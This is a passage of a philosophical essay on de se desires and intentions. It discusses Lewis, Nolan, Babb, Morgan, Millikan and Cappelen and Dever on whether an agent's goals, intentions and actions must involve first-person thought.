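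If one of Lewis's two gods came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than before, although there is no further proposition for him to want. Lewis concludes that the additional desire is irreducibly de se. We can see it as additional only if the god could have had a complete set of desires about the world without it. So Lewis's case for irreducibly de se desires requires that someone could care a great deal about which world is actual and not at all about which individual in it he is.

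A god who doesn't mind which god he is might still object to being a stone on the mountainside. His wants would then distinguish the gods from everything else in the world. But he might have no preference about that either, and Lewis's theory doesn't rule this out.

### The crusader and the snob

Lewis ends his discussion of desire by comparing a saintly crusader, who wishes she lived in a world with no avoidable misery, to a snob, who wishes he had a house in a smarter district. Each wants to be somewhere nice, the snob in ordinary space and the crusader in *logical space*, the space of all possible worlds. The comparison makes Lewis's view sound more self-regarding than the example of the gods does, but he hopes it will make us think better of the snob, not worse of the crusader.

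Even if we accept the comparison, the snob and the crusader will behave differently. The snob can get what he wants by moving house and leaving the poor part of town as it is. The crusader can't move to another possible world, so she can live in a world with less misery only by reducing the misery in this one, no matter whose it is. Two snobs may also bid against each other for the last house on a good street, but two crusaders can't compete this way, because whatever one achieves counts equally towards what the other wants.

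Many readers will still feel that Lewis has the crusader's motive wrong. They will say that she wants the misery to stop, and that her own location has nothing to do with that desire.

### Worlds without the person who wants

Nolan's *Selfless Desires* (2005) turned this complaint into an argument. He finds Lewis's theory fairly plausible for beliefs. If your belief that snow is white is true, then you live in a world where snow is white, so it may not matter much which of these we use to describe your belief. But he thinks the theory misdescribes many desires, because people care about what happens in worlds where they don't exist.

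He starts with the wish never to have existed. Lewis can easily represent a wish to *stop* existing, since many possible individuals stop existing at some time and someone could want to be like them. A person's wish never to have existed is harder to represent, because every possible individual exists in its own world, so the set of individuals she wants to be among is empty. Her wish therefore looks like a wish for something impossible, although many possible worlds without her are just as she would like.

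Nobody who wishes never to have existed can get that wish, and Nolan expects a follower of Lewis to ask whether it is a real desire. For Lewis, a desire is a state that plays a certain role in causing behaviour, and he once wrote that another unfulfillable desire was too disconnected from his conduct for him to tell whether he had it. Nolan replies that we do detect the wish never to have existed in what people do. They may say they have it, resent their parents, or become irritable when the subject comes up. He also imagines a charlatan who claims to have a time machine and offers to erase people from history for a fee. If a customer believes time travellers can change the past, the wish would explain why she pays him.

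In *Desiring to undo one's existence*, Schwarz thinks that someone can coherently wish to undo his own existence, because he may be wishing to be a different person who prevents the person he actually is from coming into existence. But it seems incoherent for him to want to do this in a way that also removes the person who did it from history. Schwarz suggests that people may be able to want the world to contain no subjects at all without being able, coherently, to want to bring this about. If so, wanting something to be true is different from wanting to make it true oneself.

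Nolan thinks that most of us prefer some worlds that don't contain us to others, though few people wish that they had never existed. He compares two worlds in which he is never conceived. In the first, kidnappers separate his parents and torture them to death six months before the date of his actual conception. In the second, his parents stay together and are happy, though they learn that they can't have children. He much prefers the second. He also thinks that many people would rather the Axis lost the Second World War, even if that meant they themselves never existed. We also have wishes about our nation, the progress of inquiry and human happiness that don't seem to have much to do with ourselves.

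According to Nolan, Lewis's theory replaces the desire that the Axis lose with the desire to be in a world where it loses, which leaves worlds without the desirer unranked. A wish that terrible things not happen becomes a wish not to be around when they do. Nolan calls this "cosmic squeamishness" and allows that some people may have it. A person obsessed with moral purity might hate nearby suffering more than distant suffering and react to it as if she feared contamination. Someone might also be glad that the Axis lost only because he would not have existed otherwise, or because he likes to have been on the winning side. But Nolan holds that most people who are glad the Axis lost are not like this.

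Nolan also thinks that the difference can affect what people do. If you would hate an Axis victory whether or not you were there to see it, you can expect a novel about one to upset you and may choose not to read it. He guesses that a person who wants there to be no poverty would be less likely to take an opportunity to avoid ever meeting a poor person than someone who merely wants to live in a world without poverty. He admits that this is a hunch about which desires tend to go together. His clearest example is a humanitarian who hallucinates that God has offered her a prize in return for her being erased from all existence. She cares whether the prize is universal happiness or the triumph of the Axis. It is hard to see why she would if she cared only about the world she was in, because she would be in neither world.

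### How a Lewisian might reply

One possible reply draws on Lewis, who thought that beliefs might be less like a list of sentences than like a map, which has no separate part for each piece of information. Anyone's map of the world as she takes it to be includes herself. So the whole map may be the same whether we describe her as believing that snow is white or as believing that she lives in a world with white snow.

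Nolan argues that this doesn't work for desire. Rationality may require you to be certain that you exist, but it doesn't require you to be indifferent between worlds where you don't exist. Two people could agree about every world that contains them and still disagree about whether an Axis victory would be worse than an Axis defeat in worlds without them. Nolan describes Sadsack, whose favourite worlds are all ones where he doesn't exist, and who may prefer, among those, the ones where the Axis loses. We might think Sadsack irrational, but we could still use his preferences to predict what he will do. Nolan notes that in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a proposition to which the agent gives no credence has no defined value, but he says a very small change to the theory would fix this.

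A Lewisian could instead concede that the two kinds of desire differ but argue that the difference doesn't matter when we make decisions. People making a choice know that they exist, so every outcome they consider includes them. Nolan grants that Lewis's model is good enough for some purposes, but he gives examples of choices it would get wrong, involving charlatans, hallucinations and predictions about one's own reactions.

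This concession matters more for the question of agent-neutral goals than for Nolan's question, because the first is about goals that people act on. Suppose Nolan is right that Lewis turns the crusader's goal into something like "that, if I exist, there be no avoidable misery". Two crusaders with this goal could want different outcomes only in worlds that contain one of them but not the other. If both are already alive, neither can bring about a world in which one of them never existed, so they will agree about every outcome that either can produce.

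Other philosophers have tried to repair the theory so that it covers the missing worlds. Schwarz points out in his 2010 blog post *Centering and self-ascription* that being in a world with no sentient life is a consistent property. Plants, rocks and regions of spacetime could have it, so it can be the object of a desire. It looks impossible only when we describe the desire as a wish that *I* have the property, and Schwarz recommends that we stop describing desires that way.

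Nolan had anticipated something like this in a footnote. He says that if we represent my wish never to have existed by the set of all individuals in worlds without me, then on Lewis's reading of such sets it becomes a wish to be something I could not possibly be. Someone who wanted to be a poached egg might have that wish too, without wanting not to exist. Schwarz can respond that he rejects this reading of the sets. A commenter on the post objected that there might also be an irreducibly first-personal wish not to exist, and suggested allowing centred worlds with nobody at the centre. Schwarz left open whether such a wish was possible, and said he wasn't sure what would count as evidence.

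Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, keeps the idea that a desire is for a property of one's own but changes the account of when a world satisfies it. On the natural account, a world satisfies my desire for a property if I have the property in that world. This makes trouble for Sadsack's desire not to exist, because many philosophers think that nobody can have a property in a world where they don't exist. Turner proposes that we combine the person with the property to get a proposition, and then ask from outside the world whether that proposition is true of it. Combining Sadsack with non-existence gives the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist, which is true of every world without him.

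Turner's own wish for world peace works the same way. Combining him with the property of being such that there is world peace gives the proposition that there is world peace. This proposition can be true of a world that he is not in, so he can prefer peaceful worlds without him to warlike ones without him. If someone objects that a real property could never produce such a proposition, Turner is willing to replace properties with functions from individuals to propositions.

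The function gives a different proposition for each person in the case of Sadsack's wish, because anyone else who had that wish would want *himself* not to exist, but it gives the same proposition for everyone in the case of the wish for peace. Turner's repair therefore keeps the distinction between irreducibly and trivially de se desires and extends it to worlds that contain none of the people concerned. It also gives everyone who wishes for peace the same aim, without qualification.

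Turner mentions a more radical solution, based on Timothy Williamson's view that everything exists necessarily. Sadsack could then want only to be non-concrete, a property he can have in other worlds. This would work, but it requires a much larger claim about existence.

Finally, Nolan thinks Lewis might have accepted the consequence and looked for another way to distinguish the humanitarian from the cosmic snob. Lewis was a *modal realist*, meaning he thought other possible worlds are as real as ours. If he was right, the worlds full of misery exist whatever anyone does, so the crusader can't sensibly want there to be no such worlds. She can only want hers not to be one of them. This gives the comparison with the snob some force. But that force comes from modal realism, which one can reject while still treating desires as attitudes to properties. Lewis remarks in the same paper that most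 analyses that use possible worlds work equally well for someone who thinks the other worlds are abstract representations.

### The self in the attitude

These replies differ over what it means for a desire to be for a property. Holton (2005), in *Indexicals & De Se Attitudes*, a course handout, helps clarify this by separating two changes that Lewis makes at once. Lewis changes the *content* of a belief from a proposition to a property, and the *attitude* to that content from believing it to ascribing it to oneself. Because the attitude changes, the content no longer has to refer to the person. The property of living in a world with less coercion, for example, doesn't refer to anyone.

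In Lewis's theory, therefore, no goal has content that must mention the agent. A critic could still say that the first person is in the attitude instead, since desiring a property is wanting to have it *oneself*. If we follow Schwarz and drop that description, nothing makes a wish for peace a wish about the person who has it. If we keep it, the first person is present in the same way when the snob wants a better address and when the gods want their world to be as it is, so it can't be what makes the snob's goal self-concerned.

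Philosophers also disagree about whether properties are the right objects of attitudes. Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, argue that they are not, at least for belief and knowledge. One of their examples is Heimson, a madman invented by Perry who thinks he is David Hume. On Lewis's theory, Heimson and Hume have the same belief, because each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume. But they don't agree, since Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Caie and Ninan argue that no simple repair gives a satisfactory account of agreement, and that Lewis's theory would make some beliefs impossible to communicate even in principle. They accept that people ascribe properties to themselves, but explain this as believing a particular kind of proposition. If the same is true of desire, which they do not discuss, then wanting a property for oneself is a special case of wanting a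 proposition to be true, rather than the reverse, as Lewis thought.

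## Whether intending to act puts the agent into the goal

Water is running from a reservoir towards a town, and an engineer standing beside the pipe can stop it by closing a valve. She wants the town not to flood. This desire doesn't have to be about her, but it isn't enough to get the valve closed. The people asleep in the town want the same thing and do nothing. The engineer differs from them because she has decided to close the valve *herself*.

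This suggests a better argument for line 2 than any so far. A desire may be impersonal, but to act on it an agent has to form an intention, and an intention is always to do something oneself. So the first person enters into whatever she acts on. An earlier critic pointed to the robot's disposition to do what it ranks highest. We can't answer this argument the way we answered that critic, because a person always intends something, and she might have to appear in what she intends.

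### Castañeda on practical thought

Castañeda, whose work Perry and Lewis built on, held that practical thinking has a first-person form of its own. Suppose the engineer knows that she always closes the valve when the siren sounds. When she hears it, she can predict "I will close the valve" without yet having decided to, just as a colleague could predict it of her. If she then decides to close the valve, she may use the same words to express an intention rather than a prediction.

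Castañeda concluded that what we intend is a *practition*, not a proposition. A practition, as he called it in *Thinking and Doing* (1975), joins an agent to an action without stating that she performs it. Francescotti (2024), in *Intention, Action, and De Se Indexicality*, reports Castañeda's analysis of "John intends to come" as roughly that John intends "I to come", where "I" is John's way of thinking of himself. "John to come" would be wrong, because John might intend to come without realizing that he is John.

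Castañeda also thought that nobody can decide what to do from a third-person point of view. Someone who works out from outside which act would be best for a certain person has only made a calculation. Deciding takes place within a perspective he called "personal, ephemeral, confrontational, and executive".

### Babb's argument

Matthew Babb drew on Castañeda in *The Essential Indexicality of Intentional Action* (2016). Morgan (2018), in *Impersonal Intentions*, sets out his argument in three lines:

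1. Intentional action and agency require intentions.
2. Intentions are essentially indexical.
3. So intentional action and agency are essentially indexical.

Babb considers the first premise close to a truism. Morgan accepts it for the sake of argument, although he notes that in one sense a spider acts intentionally without having intentions, because the whole spider, not just some part of it, directs what it does.

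Most of the dispute is about the second premise. An intention can be indexical by being about a time or a place, but Babb means that every intention is de se, or about its owner as such. "I intend to go running" fits this claim. "Jill intends Jack to go running" does not seem to, because it mentions only Jack's running. Babb replies that the sentence is incomplete, and that Jill really intends to *see to it* that Jack goes running.

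He argues that otherwise Jill would have direct authority over Jack's agency. She can cause Jack to run by nagging him, and she can make choices on his behalf. But if her intention were related to his running the way her other intentions are related to her own acts, she would literally be making his decision, and she would have to be Jack to do that.

Babb's second reason concerns conflicts between intentions. On Monday, Jill forms the intention to phone her mother at four on Thursday. On Wednesday she forgets this and agrees to meet her boss at the same time. When she notices the clash, she gives up at least one of the two intentions. Babb says a mere computer would crash here, whereas Jill recognizes the conflict "qua herself" and makes an executive decision. This underrates computers, since calendar software can detect a double booking and carry on. But even without the comparison, we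 can ask whether Jill needs a first-person thought to sort out her plans.

### Morgan's two models

Morgan agrees that Jill can't make Jack's decisions, but he doesn't think this supports the second premise. Jill might intend that the tea be in the cup, or that Ayers Rock cease to exist, and neither involves anyone else's agency. She might also intend that Jack be shot in the back, which involves Jack but not any decision of his. There may still be a reason to add "see to it" to all these descriptions, but it can't be that Jill would otherwise be deciding for someone else.

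He then describes two ways in which an intention might fail to be de se. In the *worldly intentions* model, some intentions are not about the agent at all. Jill intends that Ayers Rock cease to exist, and she presses a button that launches a missile at it. She never forms an intention to press the button. Processes below the level of her thinking select pressing the button as the means, just as they select the muscles she uses when she intentionally raises her arm. Cappelen and Dever's model of action also starts from impersonal intentions, which lead to action when they match something the agent is able to do.

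Morgan doubts that the worldly model fits most human action. Someone who destroyed a rock with a missile could normally tell us that she was pressing a button, and she couldn't do so if the choice of button were made below the level of her thinking. But Babb's claim is about every intention, so he has to show that even a god could not act as the model describes. The point about making other people's decisions does not show this.

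In Ruth Millikan's *self-name* model, every intention is about its owner but none is indexical. Millikan thinks each person has a mental name for herself that is directly connected to action. We can write Millikan's as "@RM". Her intention "@RM runs" leads her to run, and she would express it with the word "I". But "@RM" refers to Millikan in much the way that a proper name does. Babb has a different mental name, "@Babb", and no single mental sign refers to whoever is using it.

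We could reply that an intention is de se if its owner would express it with "I". Morgan points out that this would make Babb's premise true by definition, and we would still have to ask whether thoughts contain indexicals or only sentences do.

The self-name model does little to help someone who wants to keep agents out of what they intend. If the engineer has a mental name for herself and intends that the person with this name close the valve, her intention is still about her. Only the worldly model would leave her out of what she intends.

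Morgan thinks both models can explain how Jill notices the clash on Thursday and drops an intention. She may not have to recognize both intentions as hers, because a process that she is unaware of might remove the conflict, even though conflicting intentions make one person irrational in a way that they don't when they belong to two people. If she does have to notice the conflict herself, Millikan can say that she does so using her self-name. And even if she needs the de se thought "I intend this, and I also intend that", the two intentions need not be de se. Similarly, a person can notice that she believes climate change is real and also believes it isn't. Her realization is about herself, but the two beliefs are only about the climate.

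Morgan does not claim that either model is correct. He admits that there are no clear counterexamples to Babb's second premise, because whenever someone seems to have a worldly intention, we can say that she really intends to see to something.

Morgan's final objection is that the premise would not explain Perry's cases even if it were true. Suppose the shopper intends that the messy shopper stop making a mess, but does not know that he is the messy shopper. If all intentions are de se, so is this one. Yet he keeps spilling sugar until he forms a different intention, to stop making a mess himself. The premise therefore leaves unexplained why only the second intention leads him to stop. Morgan adds that similar cases arise without intentions. A man in pain may answer "yes" to "I am in pain" on a questionnaire and "don't know" to "the messy shopper is in pain", although he is the messy shopper.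 Morgan would expect a good explanation of the shopper's behaviour to extend to the questionnaire.

### Intending to and intending that

Babb and Morgan disagree about whether anyone can simply intend *that* something be the case, or whether all intending is intending *to* do something. On Babb's view, "she intends that the town not flood" is short for "she intends to see to it that the town does not flood". On Morgan's worldly model, the shorter sentence literally describes a relation between her and an outcome.

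Intending *to* do something and intending *that* something happen can differ even when the outcome concerns the person who intends it. Francescotti quotes an example that James Higginbotham credits to Michael Martin. If I intend *to* stop smoking, I intend to be the agent of my stopping. If I merely intend *that* I stop smoking, I could get what I intend by paying someone to take my cigarettes away by force.

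Francescotti concludes that Babb's argument is unsound, and he doubts that every intention has a first-person component. But he holds that actions people perform because they intend *to* perform them must originate in de se thought, and that these are a very large class of intentional actions. The engineer's closing of the valve would normally be one of them.

Philosophers who accept intending-that usually limit it. I can want it to be sunny tomorrow, but I can't intend that it be sunny, because no decision of mine settles the weather. This suggests that I can intend that something be so only if I take my intention to settle whether it is. David Velleman raised a difficulty for shared action in *How to Share an Intention* (1997). If you and I each have a say in whether we go for a walk together, it is hard to see how my intention could settle that we will. Michael Bratman replied in *I Intend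 That We J* (1999) that I can still intend that we go if I can reasonably expect my intention to lead you to agree.

The settling condition offers another explanation of Babb's example. It is odd to say that Jill just intends that Jack go running, because normally Jack settles whether he runs. But suppose he always goes running when she sends him a message. Then she can settle whether he goes, and it is much less odd to say that she intends that he go. She is still relying on him to make the decision. We can explain all this without saying that her intention is about her.

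A defender of Babb might object that the condition brings in the first person, since Jill has to think that *her* intention settles the matter. She does need that belief, and it is de se. But a belief that someone must have in order to intend something need not be part of what she intends. For example, a gambler has to believe that he can pay his stake before he can sincerely bet that a horse will win, but he is still betting only that the horse will win.

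Suppose the water can also reach the town through a second valve, which a colleague controls. If the engineer expects him to close it once she closes hers, she can intend that the town not flood. If she has no idea what he will do, she can intend to close her own valve but can only hope that the town will not flood. Her desire that the town not flood is the same in both cases, because she can want something without thinking that she can settle whether it happens.

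Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, explains why it is so hard to find a person who intends that something happen without intending to bring it about herself. Adults usually know what they intend, and they know that nobody will carry out their intentions unless they act. So a person who intends that Oxfam receive a donation will almost always intend to make this happen herself. Morgan adds that even if a state is present whenever we act, it may not explain what we do. Presumably I believe "I am I" whenever I do anything, but this belief explains almost none of my actions.

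### Gjelsvik on making something true

Babb begins with intentions as mental states. Gjelsvik, in *Indexicals*, reaches a similar conclusion from an account of what it is to do something intentionally. He says that in knowledge we take the world to be a certain way, and in intentional action we make it a certain way. He thinks reasoning can end in either. One of his examples goes like this:

1. I am driving to Stockholm.
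2. If I am driving to Stockholm, I am turning left at crossing X.
3. This place is crossing X.
4. So I am turning left at this place.

We can read this as theoretical reasoning, in which someone knows the three premises and comes to know the conclusion. In the practical version, the driver knows lines 2 and 3 but is *making* line 1 true, and she concludes by making line 4 true. Gjelsvik follows Aristotle in holding that the conclusion is the action itself, not a judgement about what would be best. After such a judgement, the driver would still have to make the turn.

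Gjelsvik argues that what an agent makes true must contain "I", citing what he calls *executive mistakes*. Someone may know which button to push in a lift and still push the wrong one. None of her relevant beliefs is false, so the mistake is only in what she does. People can make this kind of mistake only in their own attempts. Gjelsvik concludes that an agent has to represent the action as her own using "I", because a name or description would leave room for mistake about who is performing it. A man who doesn't know that he is Rolf can't intentionally make it true that Rolf is driving to Stockholm.

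This is convincing for actions like pushing a button, where what the agent is trying to do already includes her doing it, but less convincing as an argument that all intentional action is like this. One of Gjelsvik's steps is that an agent is committed not just to a thing's being done but to doing it herself. This step is incompatible with the worldly model, on which Jill is committed only to there being no rock. If the processes that select her means pick the wrong button, she too can fail without having any false beliefs.

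In *Accidentally about me*, Morgan (2018) argues for a conclusion close to Gjelsvik's. Morgan imagines a woman called Ruth who doesn't know who she is and intentionally takes a step backward. If her intention is about her only because she is Josh Dever's favourite author, it succeeds when she steps back. But if Dever had preferred Eric Hobsbawm, Ruth's intention would have been for Hobsbawm to step back, and it would still have moved Ruth's body. The intention's actual success is therefore too accidental for her to count as acting intentionally. If her intention is instead about whoever has it, its success isn't accidental in this way, because a person's intentions directly move her own body.

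This argument applies only to intentions that are about the agent in some way, so Morgan needed a further argument to deal with worldly ones. He compared giving money to Oxfam with lifting a hand. Someone who lifts her hand may have no idea whether her shoulder blade moved. But if she made sure that Oxfam received a donation, she can tell us whether she gave the money herself or persuaded someone else to. Morgan inferred that she had an intention of her own to donate, and not just a motor command she was unaware of. He concluded that worldly intentions are possible but lead to action only through intentions about oneself. By 2023 he had changed his mind and thought that an agent could act on a worldly intention directly, because whoever has an intention is the one who acts on it.

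Morgan distinguished the agent's role in the action from her place in the goal even while he thought that all intentional action requires a de se intention. When someone's goal is that Oxfam receive a donation, he said, she is not part of the goal but is involved "as the instrument".

### The valve and the town

Suppose Babb is right that every intention is de se. The engineer wants the town not to flood, intends to close the valve herself, and plans to do so by turning a wheel with her own hands. Her intention and means are first-personal, but her end, that the town not flood, is impersonal.

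The agent's intention and her end are different because either can succeed without the other. If a colleague closes the valve from the control room before she touches the wheel, the town will stay dry although she has not done what she intended. The same is true if she makes one of Gjelsvik's executive mistakes and turns the wrong wheel, which happens to send the water into a field. She might also close the valve exactly as she intended, but the town could still flood because the reservoir wall collapses.

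A defender of Babb could say that we have chosen too narrow an intention. The engineer intends to close the valve only because she also intends that the town not flood, and on Babb's view this means she intends to *see to it* that the town does not flood. Her end, then, also seems to be first-personal. If two engineers each intend to save the town single-handed, at most one of them can succeed, so by Parfit's test they don't have a common aim. For intentions of this kind, lines 2 and 3 of the argument are both true.

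But this does not make the engineer's *final* goal first-personal. That would follow only if whatever she intends most broadly were also what she wants for its own sake, which is false. If we ask why she intends to save the town, she can answer "because otherwise it will flood". Her reason is then that the town should stay dry, not that she should be the one who keeps it dry. If her colleague closes the valve first, she can give up her intention and lose nothing she cared about, unlike someone who wanted to be the town's rescuer.

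Gjelsvik says that practical reasoning needs the indexical in its premises as well as its conclusion, but this still allows the agent's goal to be impersonal. On his pattern, the engineer's reasoning would start from "I am keeping the town from flooding". That premise, like "I am driving to Stockholm", describes something the agent is already doing. Gjelsvik's pattern shows how one thing the driver does leads to another, but she may be making the whole journey only so that a sick friend is not alone, and that goal can be impersonal.

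Castañeda's view doesn't show that intending to act puts the agent into the goal either. If he is right that all deciding takes place within a first-person perspective, the engineer would think something like "I want the town not to flood, so I shall close the valve". The first "I" identifies the person who has the desire, but she wants only that the town not flood. Morgan's remark about climate beliefs applies here too, since a de se thought about one's own state doesn't make that state de se.

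To show that an agent's goal must be first-personal because the intention is, we would need to show that nobody can want an outcome for its own sake without also wanting to be the one who brings it about. Babb's two reasons and Gjelsvik's executive mistakes don't support that claim, because they concern what it takes to decide on an action and perform it.

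## Whether action needs first-person thought at all

The engineer closes the valve because she knows that she is the person standing next to it. So far we have assumed that she needs this belief, and have asked only whether her desires and intentions must also contain something first-personal. Some philosophers think that an agent can act without any first-person thought. If they are right, line 1 of the argument is false, and the argument gives us no reason to think that every goal is partly about the agent.

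### Know-how instead of an indexical

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan agrees with Perry that people need a special way of thinking about themselves in order to act, but she denies that it is indexical. On her view, it is special because of how it leads to action, not because of how it gets its reference.

Millikan argues that knowing how an indexical is related to what it refers to often doesn't help you act. Suppose you receive an undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". You know how Alvin is related to the word "I" on the card, because he wrote it, and how you are related to it, because you are holding the card. But you can't work out from this where Alvin is now or how to reach him.

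The facts we do need when we act are often about our own powers, such as whether we are strong enough to lift a stone. In one of Millikan's examples, a guard tells her that the release for her cell door is directly under her left index finger. She then only needs to know how to press that finger down.

Millikan denies that "her left index finger" brings the first person back in. She replies that her self-name, "@RM", differs from other names only because she knows how to move the person it names. If "@RM" were indexical, she would have to check whose head it was in before she could tell whom it referred to. But her thoughts never occur in anyone else's head, so she has nothing to check and can take every "@RM" to be about the same person, as she would with any other name.

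A defender of Perry could answer that who has a thought matters when we explain what several people do. If a hundred shoppers each check their own carts, we want to know what they have in common, and they don't share a name. Millikan can say that they share a kind of connection between a name and know-how. Both sides agree that the shoppers need these thoughts, but they disagree about how to classify them.

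She also suspects that we usually don't represent ourselves at all when we act. A honey bee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. No part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun, and none has to, because the dance always gives directions relative to them. Similarly, I can see where a church is relative to me without seeing any part of myself, and my intentions don't have to represent me because they only guide my own actions.

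Millikan's view is therefore hard to use against line 1. She accepts that "essential indexicals" in thought are essential and objects only to calling them indexical. Line 1 requires only a self-locating belief. The engineer's thought that the valve is within reach can be such a belief whether it contains an indexical, a self-name or, like the bee's dance, no separate part that stands for her.

### François and the action inventory

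Cappelen and Dever reject more than Millikan does. They hold that François can duck because of what he believes and wants about François, without also believing "I am François". In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they set out to refute the claim that any such explanation must be incomplete because it lacks an indexical.

In another of their examples, Herman closes a door to protect his daughter, Nora. He believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed, and he wants her not to be hurt. None of the beliefs or desires that explain his action refers to Herman, by name or otherwise.

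Explanations like these seem to fit too many people. Suppose Anais is in the room with François and has all the same beliefs and desires about him. She runs for help instead of ducking. The book accounts for such differences with the *Action Inventory Model*, which works like this:

1. François has many third-person beliefs and desires. They lead to third-person intentions, such as that François duck and that Anais fetch help.
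2. He also has an *action inventory*, the range of acts that he can perform. It includes François's ducking but not Anais's fetching help.
3. He constantly tries to match his intentions with his inventory.
4. When he notices a match, he acts. An intention without a match idles.

Anais may have exactly the same intentions as François, but she can't perform the act of François's ducking, so that intention produces no action in her. The two act differently because they are able to do different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, the philosopher Ofra Magidor explains running in a similar way: the legs that Jack lifts are Jack's, and the legs that Jill lifts are Jill's.

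Some critics took the model to be a theory of how people really act. Cappelen and Dever replied in 2017 that they had given the wrong impression by including only one model. They had meant it as a *proof of concept*, to show one way action could work without first-person thought, and they thought there were infinitely many others.

### Helpful gods and assistants

To produce more models, they take any theory of action that relies on first-person attitudes, remove those attitudes, and suppose a god plays their role in producing action. They imagine a world in which things never cause other things directly. When one billiard ball hits another, a god sees this and makes the second ball move. When Jones wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, the god sends him to the refrigerator.

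If François believes that François is in danger and wants François not to be, a helpful god sends him under the table. A less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François". A more demanding one waits until François *knows* that François is in danger. Cappelen and Dever think all these gods are possible, so they see no more reason to say that action requires a first-person belief than that it requires knowledge.

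In another case, an absent-minded chief executive called Jeeve Stobs has assistants instead of a god. He doesn't keep track of where he is or where his beer is. He says "Beer!" and an assistant finds one and brings it to him. He says "Go to Palo Alto!" and an assistant carries him to a car and drives him there. If he becomes too distracted even to give orders, the assistants can monitor his brain and do what he wants.

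Stobs's assistants presumably need to know where they themselves are. Cappelen and Dever reply that this doesn't matter, because they are explaining Stobs's action and Stobs doesn't need to know where he is. They also suggest that every assistant could have an assistant, without end, so that nobody in the chain would act unassisted.

It is less clear that Stobs himself acts. When people read his mind and carry him to a car, it seems more natural to say that they take him to Palo Alto than that he goes there. But Cappelen and Dever point out that we all have assistants of a sort, in the processes that work out which muscles to use when we decide to move. We don't normally say that those processes act instead of us.

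Cappelen and Dever also argue that an agent can fit her actions to her circumstances without having beliefs about everything that makes them fit. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player runs so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate, but he doesn't need any beliefs about tangents. They say that we commit the *overrepresentation fallacy* if we infer that an agent has to represent her relation to something because she has to be in the right relation to it.

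### One thing under two names

If first-person thought isn't essential, we need some other explanation of why Perry's shopper changed what he did. Cappelen and Dever retell the story with Superman. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When he realizes that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. As in Perry's version, a new belief changes what the shopper does, but here the belief isn't about himself.

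Ninan's *De Se Attitudes and Action* (2019) credits Magidor's *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), among other works, with observing that the first person plays no essential role in Perry's argument. Perry's shopper fails to recognize himself, just as people often fail to recognize one thing under two names. If that were the whole puzzle, it would be the ordinary puzzle of how someone can believe that Mark Twain was a writer and deny that Samuel Clemens was.

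Ninan accepts this point about the shopper, but he thinks the bear attack is different because neither hiker is confused about who anyone is.

In his version of the story, a bear is chasing Al while Betty looks on, and both want the bear to leave. Al believes "if I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so he rolls up. We would expect the same of anyone with his belief and desire. Betty could have a belief that is true in the same circumstances as Al's, which she might put as "if you roll up", "if Al rolls up" or "if the man in the red hat rolls up". Whichever of these she believes, she has no reason to roll up herself.

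Two beliefs are *truth-conditionally equivalent* if, necessarily, one is true exactly when the other is. Ninan calls them *motivationally equivalent* if, other things being equal, each would lead the person who had it to do the same thing when combined with the same other attitudes. He hypothesizes that for many first-person beliefs, nobody else can have a belief equivalent in both ways.

This isn't true of beliefs about Mark Twain. Carl wants to visit Twain's grave and believes that Twain is buried in Elmira, so he is inclined to go to Elmira. Diane also wants to visit Twain's grave. If she believes that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira and that Mark Twain is buried in Poughkeepsie, she will go to Poughkeepsie. But she would have gone to Elmira if she had shared Carl's belief that Mark Twain is buried there. Betty can't remove the difference between her and Al in this way.

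This is a good reply to the charge that Perry's cases are only about names. It doesn't prove that every action needs a first-person belief, and Ninan doesn't use it to argue for that. He calls the stronger claim interesting and "not wholly implausible", but doesn't pursue it.

### Abilities and what explains them

If the act is Al's rolling up, the inventory explains why Betty doesn't do it, since she can't. In an earlier paper, Ninan objected that *rolling up* is also an act, and that Al and Betty can both perform it, so we still want to know why only Al does.

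Cappelen and Dever answer that we shouldn't expect people with the same attitudes to act alike under every description of what they do. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may not both do something dangerous, for example, because only one may be in a dangerous situation. On their view, if two people share both attitudes and available acts, each will do something with the same content, such as making it the case that Al rolls up. They think this regularity is enough for everyday psychology.

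They add in a footnote that they could recover nearly all of the pattern Ninan wants by comparing people's beliefs and desires "minus specification of agent". Al's belief that Al is in danger would then be classed with Betty's belief that Betty is in danger. But to leave out the agent, we first have to know which person mentioned in the belief is the one who holds it. Lewis's centred worlds were designed to mark that. The concession therefore reintroduces first-person classification into the theory, although the agents themselves may not need to represent it.

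Torre has a different objection to the inventory. He imagines a man whose trousers catch fire while Susan stands nearby. The man stops, drops and rolls, and she runs for the fire extinguisher. Torre then supposes that Susan, without knowing it, has the magical power to make him stop, drop and roll. That act is now in her inventory, and she shares his third-person attitudes, but she still doesn't perform it. It seems she would first have to believe that it was something *she* could do.

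Cappelen and Dever reply that people can do things without believing they can. An exhausted runner may be sure she can't finish an ultramarathon and finish it anyway. They say that if the man on fire doesn't believe he can stop, drop and roll, he will match Susan in all his attitudes and still act differently. Habit would explain the difference, since he is used to moving his body and she isn't used to doing magic.

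The ultramarathon is a good counterexample to the claim that an agent must believe she can do whatever she does, but not to line 1, because the runner knows that she is the one running. The man on fire and Susan still differ in some of their attitudes. In Torre's story, he would say "my pants are on fire" and she would say "your pants are on fire". To make them match, we would also have to take away his belief that his own pants are on fire, and it is then much less obvious that he would drop to the ground out of habit.

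### The raffle and the glass of water

Bermúdez argues directly that impersonal explanations are incomplete. His argument has three premises:

1. An explanation doesn't correctly reconstruct someone's practical reasoning if an agent could have all the attitudes it cites and not act.
2. An agent who has all the attitudes in an impersonal explanation won't act if she believes that she isn't the person it refers to.
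3. For any impersonal explanation, an agent could have all those attitudes and also believe this.

François, for instance, could believe that François is about to be shot while thinking that he himself is Napoleon. He might then stay where he was.

Cappelen and Dever point out that the second premise assumes that the explanation refers to the agent. The explanation of why Herman closed the door doesn't refer to him, so it includes nobody he could fail to recognize as himself.

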